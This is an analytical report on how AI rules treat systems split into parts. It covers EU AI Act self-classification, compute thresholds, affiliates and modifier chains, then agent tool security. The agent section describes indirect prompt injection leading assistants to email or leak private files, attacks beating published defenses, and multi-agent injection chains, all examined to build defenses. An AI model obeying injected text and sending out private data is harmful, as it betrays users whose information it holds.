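*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules, kept this registration but reduced what providers have to enter. The original proposal aimed in part to reduce the burden of registration, according to its summary on IPEX, a website where EU parliaments exchange documents. The final text deletes point 7 of Annex VIII, section B, which required a short summary of the grounds for considering the system not high-risk, and point 9, which required a list of the member states where the system was available. Providers still have to state the system's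 purpose and the condition they rely on.

Of the two deletions, losing the summary matters more for split systems. An entry for the parser will show that its vendor relies on the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, but need not explain why or mention that the parser feeds a scorer. An authority can still ask for the full assessment, but Article 6(4) gives no such right to journalists, rejected applicants or rival companies, so fewer people can notice a bad argument.

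The database may still help. If one provider has registered several exempt hiring tools and also sells a high-risk one, an authority has reason to ask whether the tools work together. The European Commission encourages deployers to check the database before they buy, and an employer is well placed to do so because it knows which products it plans to connect.

It is not entirely clear when the duty to register starts. The amendment postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Article 6, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The duty to register is in Article 49, which belongs to Section 5, so the postponement does not literally cover it. But a provider can hardly rely on an exemption from rules that don't apply yet, so the duty probably has little practical effect before that date.

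The European Union's high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market on that date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged suite from before the deadline, but adding a scorer to it later would probably count as a significant change.

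### How authorities find and correct a wrong classification

Article 80 of the Act covers systems that a provider has wrongly exempted. If a market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to think that an exempt system is high-risk, it must evaluate the system using the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines, which gives the guidelines some practical force. If the authority finds the system is high-risk, it requires the provider to bring the system into compliance and can set a deadline.

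The consequences depend partly on intent. A provider that made an honest mistake can correct it, but faces a fine if it does not comply in time. If the authority finds that the provider misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk requirements, it can fine the provider for that alone. The European Commission lists these powers in paragraph 117 as safeguards against circumvention. An authority might prove intent with an email proposing to divide a product to exempt its modules, but intent will be harder to prove if the provider keeps its reasons out of writing.

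Article 99 sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of a provider's main obligations. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the limit is €60 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two amounts applies, so a vendor with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000. The European Union's amendment extends this lower limit to small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown the medium-sized category. For many vendors of HR software, the expected fine may be less than the cost of compliance, especially if evaluations are rare.

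The amendment also gives the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, exclusive authority over many systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group. A hiring suite that a large AI developer builds on its own language model could be one of them. The Office can inspect premises, demand access to systems and explanations of how they work, and order companies to keep data. Access matters with a split system because the connection between two modules may be visible only in a configuration file.

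An authority's hardest task may be finding a reason to investigate. A rejected applicant sees only the rejection email, not the four modules behind it. If the system were classified as high-risk, the employer would have to tell applicants that it was using the system, and Article 86 would give them a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision. An employer that trusts a wrong exemption provides neither the notice nor the explanation, so applicants lack some of the evidence that could reveal the misclassification.

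Equality bodies and other fundamental rights authorities can also discover mistakes. Under the amended Article 77, they can request documentation through the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work. An equality body investigating a pattern of rejections could ask for the exemption assessments of every module the employer used.

### Evidence on self-classification

Article 6(3) does not apply yet, so there is no record of how authorities enforce it. The available evidence comes from an exercise done before the Act was final and from a New York City law with a similar weakness.

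In *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), appliedAI rated 106 AI systems used in business functions. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not decide on the other 40%, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The study is now mainly of historical interest because appliedAI was working from unfinished legislation and without the Commission's guidelines. Its sample was also not random. The study shows that specialists often couldn't classify a system from the legal text, but not that providers classify systems wrongly.

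New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an annual bias audit, publish the results and notify candidates. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found published audits from 18, or about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

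The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no automated tool, and others may have concluded that their recruiters kept enough discretion. Wright and colleagues could not distinguish these employers from ones that ignored the law, and neither could an applicant. The exemption in Article 6(3) creates the same problem when a provider decides that its system doesn't materially influence a decision, although the EU's registration requirement should leave more of a record.

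The New York State Comptroller's 2025 audit of the city's enforcement reviewed the same 32 companies that the city agency had checked. The agency had found one case of noncompliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases. The sample is small and the auditors did not establish that each case was a violation, but the gap suggests that outside review achieves little if the reviewer does not look closely. The agency had also relied mainly on complaints and received only two in about two years.

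### Self-assessment or outside review

Self-assessment is riskier for a split system than for a simple one, because a provider that wants a low risk tier also chooses where to divide the system. An outsider who receives separate assessments of three modest tools may have no reason to suspect that they form one product.

The main argument for self-assessment is that there is too little capacity for outside review. The European Union postponed the high-risk rules partly because of delays in setting up national assessment bodies. According to the European Parliament, only one of the harmonized standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. If every CV parser had needed a review before sale, there would have been a long queue, and reviewers would have had few clear criteria to apply.

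Mandatory outside review of exemptions would also have had the odd result of subjecting the parser in the hiring example to more checks before sale than the high-risk scorer, which the vendor can assess itself. Outside assessment before sale is unusual even for high-risk Annex III systems. The European Union notes that the outside bodies' role under Annex III currently concerns only biometric systems.

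In its 2023 negotiating position, the European Parliament proposed that a provider that considered its system not to pose a significant risk should notify the national authority, which would have three months to object. Lawmakers replaced this with documentation and registration. Notification would have given authorities a chance to catch mistakes early, but a reviewer who saw one module at a time could still have approved every part of a scoring system that had been split up.

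Authorities would probably get more from a limited number of reviews by concentrating on exempt modules that pass data to a high-risk system. They could request the assessments for all the modules together and test the connections. Employers buying software can do a simpler check by asking for the exemption assessments of all the modules they plan to connect.

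## Choose a rule for adding parts together

An aggregation rule states when a regulator should count separate parts, amounts or companies together. The AI Act's whole-system rule is one example. Someone drafting a tiering scheme could use that rule, or one that adds up a quantity (such as the computation used to train a model), counts affiliated companies as one, or forbids splitting done to evade a threshold.

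| Rule | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs honest firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the functional whole | Modules that together do a regulated task | Combinations whose purpose nobody has stated | Uncertainty about where a system ends |
| Add up a quantity | Work divided into stages or batches | Danger that does not grow with the quantity | Record-keeping, and duties for large but harmless products |
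| Count affiliates together | A small subsidiary doing risky work for a rich parent | Independent firms that cooperate by contract | A group's duties for its smallest members |
| Forbid evasive splitting | Schemes the drafter did not foresee | Accidental splits, and evasive ones with a good excuse | Suspicion of ordinary business habits |

Lawmakers used versions of all four before they regulated AI, so some of the problems are predictable.

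### The functional whole in medical software

Medical-device regulators have long dealt with software that does several things. *Multiple Function Device Products*, guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in July 2020, defines a function as a distinct purpose of a product. A program that stores, transfers and analyzes patient data has three functions, and perhaps only the analysis needs FDA review. The FDA doesn't review the other two separately, but it considers whether they affect the safety or effectiveness of the analysis. If the storage function could corrupt a reading before the program analyzes it, the maker has to address that risk.

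The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents national authorities, gives similar advice in MDCG 2019-11, revised in June 2025. A manufacturer may divide software into medical and non-medical modules, and only the medical ones have to meet the device rules. The manufacturer must identify the boundaries between modules based on their intended purpose. If a medical module is used with other modules, the whole combination has to be safe, including the connections.

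Either approach would work for the CV parser in the hiring example. An assessor would check how the parser's errors change the scorer's results, but the parser would not have to meet every high-risk requirement. This would cost an honest vendor less than the Commission's proposal, which moves the whole parser into the high-risk tier.

The comparison is weaker when no component needs review by itself, because both approaches start from a medical function and then look at the functions around it. For example, neither of the split scorer's two modules would look high-risk to an assessor. The FDA's definition could help because it treats a function as a purpose rather than a piece of code. Ranking applicants could then be a function of the two modules together, though someone would still have to notice that purpose.

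### The EU's compute threshold

A number is easier to check than a purpose, and the AI Act uses one to classify general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. A model is in the higher "systemic risk" tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators presume that they do if training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments, keeps this figure. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

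Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. According to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), these rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain the procedure and the arithmetic. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it has to supply the evidence and comply in the meantime. It can't argue that its safeguards have removed the risk.

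The burden on honest firms grows as large training runs become more common. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

### What counts towards the total

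Under the general rule, providers count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page mentions pre-training (the large first stage of training), fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. If a provider generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, it has to count the computation for all 100.

Dividing the training into stages does not lower the total. The European Commission treats everything the provider does after the start of the large pre-training run as development of the same model, even after release. If a company trains a model with $0.9 \times 10^{25}$ operations, sells it, and later adds $0.2 \times 10^{25}$, the model's total is $1.1 \times 10^{25}$.

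Providers may leave out:

- evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers look for weaknesses;
- experiments that improve the model only through what the researchers learn from them;
- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's answers during training;
- the training of a parent model used for distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an existing one.

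The last exclusion matters most for splitting. Suppose a company trains a parent model with $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, keeps it in-house, and uses it to teach a smaller model. If the smaller model takes $0.3 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train and the parent uses $0.1 \times 10^{25}$ to write private training data, the smaller model's total is $0.4 \times 10^{25}$. Customers get some of the parent's abilities in a model far below the threshold. The Commission could reply that the parent is on the market too, because it treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for a process essential to a product. It is debatable whether teaching another model is such a process. The first version of New York's RAISE Act was more direct. It covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

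The figures are also approximate, because a provider only has to believe, in its best judgment, that its estimate is accurate to within 30%. A reported $0.8 \times 10^{25}$ could therefore represent an actual $1.04 \times 10^{25}$. Providers must document their assumptions, and a regulator might start by reviewing the documents of providers that report figures just below the threshold.

### Two models offered as one service

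Suppose a company trains two separate models with $0.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations each and sells them as one service, which sends each request to the more suitable model. Training both took $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, but the presumption doesn't apply because Article 51 concerns the computation used to train one model. The Commission's guidelines contain no rule for adding up the models in a service.

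If the company merged the two sets of weights (the numbers a model learns in training), it would have to count the computation that went into both. The total would be $1.2 \times 10^{25}$, which is above the threshold.

It is less clear what happens if both models grew out of the same pre-training run. They might count as one model, because the European Commission includes all the provider's later development in the original model's lifecycle, although it may not have been thinking of two branches sold side by side. The company would count the shared run only once. If that run took $s \times 10^{25}$ operations, the total would be

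$$(0.6 + 0.6 - s) \times 10^{25} = (1.2 - s) \times 10^{25},$$

which exceeds the threshold only if $s$ is less than 0.2. Most of the computation usually goes into pre-training, so the pair would probably stay below the threshold even on this strict reading.

The Commission could still designate one or both models. The criteria, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, include parameter count and training data size as well as computation. The Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. If each model could call the other as a tool, the case for designation might be stronger, but the designation would still apply to a model rather than the service.

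Adding the two figures together would not clearly improve the law. When the service sends a request to only one model, the answer draws on $0.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations of training, so the sum overstates what the customer gets. If the models check and extend each other's work, they may do things that neither can do alone, but the sum does not predict how much more they can do. A drafter worried about such services could use the sum as a reason to test the whole service, then base its tier on the results.

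### Three modifications by different firms

A company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the result only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. The new provider generally has to document only its own changes, but it also takes on the systemic-risk duties if the original was a systemic-risk model.

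A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute takes a third of the relevant threshold as its limit instead. This is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations if the original is a systemic-risk model and $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ if it is not. If the original was trained with $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, a modifier that knows this figure can use up to $3 \times 10^{24}$, which is 90 times the limit for one that doesn't.

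Suppose a model took $0.7 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train. Three unrelated firms modify it in turn, each using 20% of that amount.

| Stage | Operations added ($10^{25}$) | Running total ($10^{25}$) | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original provider | 0.70 | 0.70 | |
| Firm A | 0.14 | 0.84 | 20% |
| Firm B | 0.14 | 0.98 | 20% |
| Firm C | 0.14 | 1.12 | 20% |

Together the firms have added 60%, but none has reached a third on its own, and the guidelines contain no rule for adding up the work of different modifiers. If each modification were compared with the model the firm received, firm B's share would fall to 16.7% and firm C's to 14.3%.

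The final model has nevertheless passed $10^{25}$. When a company builds on existing weights, the European Commission includes the computation used to produce them in the new model's total, so the presumption seems to apply to the final model. But in what looks like an oversight, it is hard to say who should notify the Commission, because the original provider's own model is at $0.7 \times 10^{25}$ and firm C is not a provider under the one-third test.

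If the original provider had hired the three firms, their work would be part of its own model's development, and the provider would have to count the full $1.12 \times 10^{25}$. If one independent firm had made all three changes, it would make sense to treat them as a single modification of 60%, though the Commission does not address this case.

The Commission could also decide that firm C changed the model significantly despite using only 20%, since the one-third test is indicative. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose combining a compute threshold with a check for new or increased risks. The check would help with small but dangerous changes, because removing a model's safety training can take very little computation. For a chain of modifiers, it would need to compare the final model with the original, because three comparisons of neighboring versions might each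 show only a modest change.

A drafter could close the gap by making each modifier count all changes made since the original provider released the model. Firm B would then be at 40% and firm C at 60%, so both would become providers, and firm C would have to notify the Commission. But firm C would need figures from two firms it may never have dealt with, and would take on duties largely because of their work.

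### Cumulative effects in environmental law

A similar problem arose in EU environmental law in the 1990s. Member states had to assess projects likely to have significant effects on the environment, but could set thresholds for some kinds of project. Ireland required no assessment for peat extraction on less than 50 hectares. In Case C-392/96, *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the Court of Justice ruled that Ireland had exceeded its discretion by considering only the size of projects and ignoring their nature, location and cumulative effect. The Court reasoned that splitting projects must not defeat the purpose of the law.

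Some of the splitting the Court had in mind involved several companies. Different developers could plant forests near one another without an assessment if each stayed below 70 hectares over three years. The Court needed to find only that projects with a significant combined effect could all escape assessment, not that any developer had meant to evade the rule.

This reasoning fits the three modifiers well because they all change the same model, as peat companies might dig up the same bog. It fits the two models in one service less well. An official can find a bog on a map and see which projects affect it, but separately trained models have no shared location, so a drafter would have to define what connects them.

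The judgment also concerned a government's duty to write adequate thresholds, and it does not settle which developer should pay for assessing the combined effect. Charging only the last developer to arrive gives companies a reason to hurry, while charging all of them may leave the first with a bill years after it finished its work.

### Affiliated companies in California and New York

Companies can also split themselves. If a law applies only to large developers, a company could train its model in a subsidiary with few staff and almost no revenue.

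California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets its rule for adding parts together in its definitions. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's figure. It counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner, directly or through intermediaries. Large frontier developers have extra duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

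New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computation to train frontier models. Amendments that became law in 2026 brought its definitions close to California's, with the same threshold of $10^{26}$ operations and a revenue test of $500 million that includes affiliates. The amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

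Suppose a laboratory with $20 million in revenue belongs to a group that earns $900 million elsewhere. If the laboratory trains a frontier model, it is a large frontier developer under either law. The rule is easy to apply because corporate groups already know which companies they control, and it hardly burdens independent startups.

But California adds up the affiliates' revenue, not their computation. If two sister companies each trained a model with $0.6 \times 10^{26}$ operations, neither would be a frontier developer, whatever the group's revenue. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and other material modifications that a developer makes to an earlier model. However, the developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computation to pass the threshold, so a chain of independent modifiers would probably escape this law too.

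The rule also depends on control, so a cloud company's revenue does not count if it funds a laboratory, supplies its chips and sells its model but does not control the laboratory. This seriously limits the rule for composite systems, because their parts often come from companies linked only by a contract. Counting affiliates together would not cover an employer that connects one vendor's CV reader to another's scoring engine.

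### Cash deposits and the problem of intent

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Under 31 U.S.C. 5324, structuring transactions to evade that report is a crime. Someone who deposits $27,000 as $9,000 on each of three days to avoid the report commits the offense, even if the money is legal. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison.

An evasion rule of this kind can catch schemes that no drafter foresaw, because it applies however the person divided the money. But it requires proof of the person's state of mind. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler who owed a Nevada casino $160,000 went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each, plainly to avoid the reports. The Supreme Court still overturned his conviction, because the jury had not been required to find that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement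 later the same year, but prosecutors must still prove that the person meant to evade a report.

The rule has also harmed honest people. In 2017, the inspector general for the US tax service reviewed 278 structuring investigations and found that in 91% of them the money appeared to come from legal sources. For example, a shop might keep its deposits small because its insurance covers only $10,000 of cash on the premises, and an investigator may be unable to tell its bank statements from a smuggler's.

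Intent would be even harder to prove for AI. Cash is uniform, so a row of deposits just below $10,000 is at least suspicious, but engineers divide almost all software into modules. A company can also have several motives at once. Its engineers may want modules they can test separately, its sales staff may want a cheaper entry product, and its lawyers may like the lower risk tier. An authority would have to show which motive led to the split, and the company could truthfully cite the first two. In the chain of three modifiers, perhaps no one intended to evade the rules.

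### Objective tests in place of intent

US banks must add up the cash transactions they know are by or for the same person on one business day. Two deposits of $6,000 on the same day therefore require a report, whatever the customer's reasons. Structuring is also a crime, but punishing someone for it requires proof of intent.

A drafter could divide the work in the same way for AI, using observable facts to decide the risk tier and intent to decide the penalty. Several facts could replace a finding about motive:

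- The provider prices, advertises or documents the parts as a set.
- One part sends its output to another by default.
- The same company controls the suppliers of the parts.
- Few customers use one part without the others.
- The supplier released the parts within a short period, and together they exceed a threshold that each stays just below.

None of these is reliable alone. Most people who have an office suite's word processor also have its spreadsheet, but that doesn't make the two a single system for the purpose of assessing risk. A scheme could instead presume that parts belong together when one company supplies them and one part's output feeds another, unless the provider shows that they are used independently. The provider has the sales figures and configuration files, so it can produce this evidence more easily than an authority can.

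The choice of rule should also depend on the harm. For hiring or lending, the functional whole is the natural starting point, because the harm comes from what the combined product does to an applicant, and a small model can cause that harm as easily as a large one. For a model's general capabilities, a compute threshold has the advantage that a developer can estimate the figure before training begins. The threshold should probably also apply to the combined computation of affiliates, at least when they build on the same weights or sell their models as one service. To limit the burden on honest firms, the rule could at first require only a notification and a test of the whole when the combined threshold is crossed, and impose the full duties if the test found a risk.

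## Assess an agent built from low-risk tools

Legal rules for assessing parts together work best when someone has combined the parts in advance, but an agent combines its tools as it works. It may use the same three tools to write a research summary and later to send a private file to a stranger, so an assessor has to rate combinations the agent has not yet made.

A language model needs a program called a harness to open a file or send a message. The harness gives the model a list of tools with a short description of each. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and its arguments, such as a file name or an email address. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context, the text the model reads before choosing its next step. The context also contains the user's request, and anything in the context can affect what the model does next.

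### How organizations rate tools

The simplest scheme has two tiers. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant that runs read-only tools by itself and asks the user to approve other tool calls. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents, allows more detail. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes its annotations, which mark a tool as read-only, destructive, or "open-world", meaning it interacts with outside systems.

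OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends rating each action by its impact, because approving a familiar service does not mean approving everything it can do. Searching a firm's support tickets is less risky than changing them or sending them outside the firm. Ratings can also go out of date if an update adds a write action to a read-only connector, so OpenAI advises blocking new actions until the right person has reviewed them.

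These schemes mostly rate what a single call does to the system it touches. Opening a payroll file leaves the payroll system unchanged, so it gets a low rating. But it also copies the salaries into the model's context, and the model can include them in the arguments of a later call.

Approving tools one at a time can fail even when nobody is attacking the firm. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep processing invoices. The firm may have approved the vendor and the amount, but it never authorized the agent to enter a contract.

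### An assistant that reads files, fetches pages and sends email

Suppose a firm gives an assistant three tools: one reads private files, one fetches web pages and one sends email. An employee asks it to compare a supplier's published terms with the firm's contract and email a summary to a colleague. If an attacker has tampered with the supplier's page, the data could move like this:

1. The assistant opens the contract, which puts private text into the context.
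2. It fetches the supplier's page, which contains instructions that the attacker wrote for AI agents. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection.
3. The model mistakes the instructions for part of its task and writes a call that emails the contract to the attacker.
4. The harness sends the email, because the assistant may use the email tool.

The assistant can also leak data without email, by fetching a web page. To fetch a page, it sends a web address to a server, and that address can contain stolen text. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that any tool that can make a web request can leak data this way. The file reader and the page fetcher are therefore enough to steal data, even though a permission list would probably show both as read-only.

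| Change to the assistant | Theft by email | Theft through a web address | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove file access | Blocked | Blocked | No work with the firm's documents |
| Remove email | Blocked | Still possible | No messages |
| Have a person approve each email | Blocked if the person checks carefully | Still possible | Time |
| Fetch only from a fixed list of trusted addresses | Blocked, unless a file contains the attacker's text | Blocked | No open web research |

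Removing file access is the only single change that reliably blocks both routes, but it makes the assistant useless for this task. A firm that wants to keep all three tools could combine the fixed list with approval of emails.

Approval has to come just before data leaves the system, because an employee who approves opening the contract can't know what the supplier's page will contain a minute later. OpenAI adds that reviewers need to see the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. They can't judge the action from a dialog that only requests permission to use email.

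### From combinations to properties

An assessor could try to repeat this analysis for every combination of tools. For 20 tools, there are

$$\binom{20}{2} = 190 \text{ pairs} \quad \text{and} \quad \binom{20}{3} = 1140 \text{ triples}.$$

Reviewing every pair and triple of 20 tools would take over 220 hours at ten minutes each. A twenty-first tool would add another 20 pairs and 190 triples. Even a complete list of combinations would not be enough to assess the risk, which also depends on the arguments passed to each tool. An agent that reads a contract and emails it uses the same two tools whether the recipient is the firm's lawyer or a thief.

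It is much quicker to ask a few questions about each tool. Can it reach private data? Can it bring in text that an outsider wrote? Can it change something or communicate outside? Twenty tools then need 60 answers. If $P(t)$ is the set of properties that tool $t$ has, the agent's properties are

$$P(\text{agent}) = P(t_1) \cup P(t_2) \cup \dots \cup P(t_{20}),$$

and the assessor looks closely at any agent that has all three. Like Sandhu's database labels, this test can find only dangers that someone has made into a property. It also flags some harmless agents, such as one that could leak a file but would never have a reason to open it.

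Willison proposed a version of this test in June 2025, advising users to avoid combining the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. A single tool can have all three. GitHub's MCP server could read issues that anyone can post, access private repositories and publish changes, so someone checking only for dangerous combinations of tools would have missed it. Vendors have usually fixed such flaws in their own products quickly, but they can't protect a user who connects one company's file reader to another company's browser.

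Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs (A);
- it can access sensitive systems or private data (B);
- it can change state or communicate externally (C).

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it. Meta also allows an agent to change its pair of properties during a session if the change breaks the path. The assistant in the example could fetch the supplier's page, then lose web and email access for the rest of the session before opening the contract. The attacker's text might still distort the summary, but the assistant could no longer send the contract anywhere.

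### Criticisms of the three-property rules

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed Meta's rule because the trifecta covers only data theft, while an attacker may also want an agent to delete or alter something. But Willison soon objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state as safe, even though this pair can do harm without any private data. For example, an agent that reads public comments and edits a firm's website could publish whatever a commenter told it to. One of the rule's authors accepted the criticism and said Meta had corrected the diagram. The rule is now best understood as a minimum that prevents the worst results of prompt injection.

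Meta also says that the rule doesn't address an agent's ordinary mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. The rule would not have stopped the invoice agent, whose problem was a purchase nobody had authorized.

The rule applies to one session, but if an agent keeps notes between sessions, text from a web page on Monday could influence what it does with private files on Tuesday. OpenAI includes this kind of persistent influence among the failures that firms should test for. An assessor should probably treat an agent's memory as a source of untrusted content unless the firm controls what goes into it.

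It seems better to rely on limits that still hold when the model has been fooled than to let an agent have all three properties and use a filter to catch malicious text. Willison dismisses products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying. The post on Meta's rule also covers *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defenses against attackers who could adapt their attempts. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, and human testers defeated all 12.

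### Information-flow control

The three-property rules restrict an agent based on what it could do, even when it is doing something harmless. Information-flow control is more precise because it tracks the data during each task. Microsoft describes three steps.

1. Label the data. One label records whether a piece of data comes from a trusted source, and another records who may read it.
2. Carry the labels along. Anything the agent produces from several sources is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people who could read all of the sources may read it.
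3. Check the labels before each tool call. A program outside the model then allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

If $R(x)$ is the set of people who may read $x$, a text $z$ made from $x$ and $y$ has

$$R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y).$$

In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco has asked about the figures. A reply based on both emails can go only to people allowed to read both, {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco in, the agent could have replied without asking.

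This is Denning's rule for secrecy classes, with trust added. It suits the file assistant because the contract already has a restrictive label and the danger is a leak.

In the assistant's case, the contract is trusted, and only the employee and the legal team may read it. The supplier's page is public and untrusted. After the assistant reads both, its context is untrusted and restricted to the contract's readers. It may email a summary to a colleague on the legal team but not to the attacker. Microsoft also suggests allowing an agent to call a read-only tool that reaches outside systems only if every argument is public, which would close the web-address route.

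With simple labeling, one untrusted page taints the whole context, and the agent can then do very little without approval. Newer systems avoid this by using two models, an idea Willison proposed in 2023. A planning model receives the user's request but not the untrusted text, which the harness stores in named variables. A second model, which has no tools, can read a variable and, for example, summarize it. The planner can then call the email tool to send the summary without reading it.

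In CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), the planner writes the whole task as a short program before it sees any results. CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may read it, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a later system based on CaMeL. FIDES, from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), is more flexible because its planner may open a variable if it accepts the taint, or ask the second model a question with a fixed set of answers. For example, the planner needs only a yes or a no to learn whether an email asks for a meeting, which leaves an attacker little room to insert instructions.

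### Protection and lost usefulness

The FIDES researchers tested their system on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office tasks and a collection of prompt injections. With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an unprotected agent. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded when it only hid untrusted text in variables, and none succeeded when it also checked the labels before each call. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

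| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Simple labels with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES lost nearly half of the banking and Slack tasks. Some of these failures came from the model, and a stronger one, o1, raised the travel score from 41% to 68%. The designers intended other failures, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which a defense against injected instructions has to prevent.

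The perfect security score depends on the labels. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a firm can't list the attacks it will face. Labels are also easy to get wrong. For instance, GitHub's MCP server can label everything from a private repository as trusted, even though an employee may have pasted an outsider's text into it.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that these comparisons make information-flow control look worse than it is. They say real agents usually ask for approval before risky actions, so comparisons should measure how many approvals a defense saves. In their tests on AgentDojo with o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed, while FIDES needed about 19. Their own system, PRUDENTIA, tells the planner about the labels and policies so that the planner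 can avoid unnecessary violations. PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the agent that always asked.

PRUDENTIA reduces the number of approvals by letting users endorse some data as trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This should reduce the fatigue that makes people click through warnings, but it also makes the single endorsement more important because it covers all ten actions. The experiment assumed that a person would stop any harmful action that reached them, so it did not measure how often a tired employee would endorse the wrong email.

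Companies have begun to offer these methods. In May, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Researchers are also extending the labels. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists two successors: NeuroTaint, which tracks untrusted influence through a model as well as through ordinary code, and Agent-Sentry, which checks whether untrusted sources have affected sensitive arguments. However, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes existing methods as too slow for many agents that must respond quickly.

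Results may also not carry over to other kinds of agent. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's main principle to agents that run shell commands, and attacks succeeded about as often as before. The researchers limit this finding to their own adaptation. Still, a shell can do almost anything on a computer, so an assessor should not assume that a defense tested on email and calendar tools will work there.

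### Protected agents that are unsafe together

A defense can fail when the agents it protects are combined. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and a coordinator assigned work to the other two. The coordinator correctly treated the database's contents as untrusted, but pasted a summary of them into its instructions to the messaging agent. That agent trusts its instructions, so it obeyed an injection hidden in the database and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

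The researchers prove that in any system with at least two agents and one untrusted source, where the agents can pass results on freely, some request will let untrusted text control an agent. Their remedy is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so that the receiving agent's planner never reads the data.

They tested the remedy on five models, with 949 attacked tasks for each model and setup.

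| Setup | Average share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
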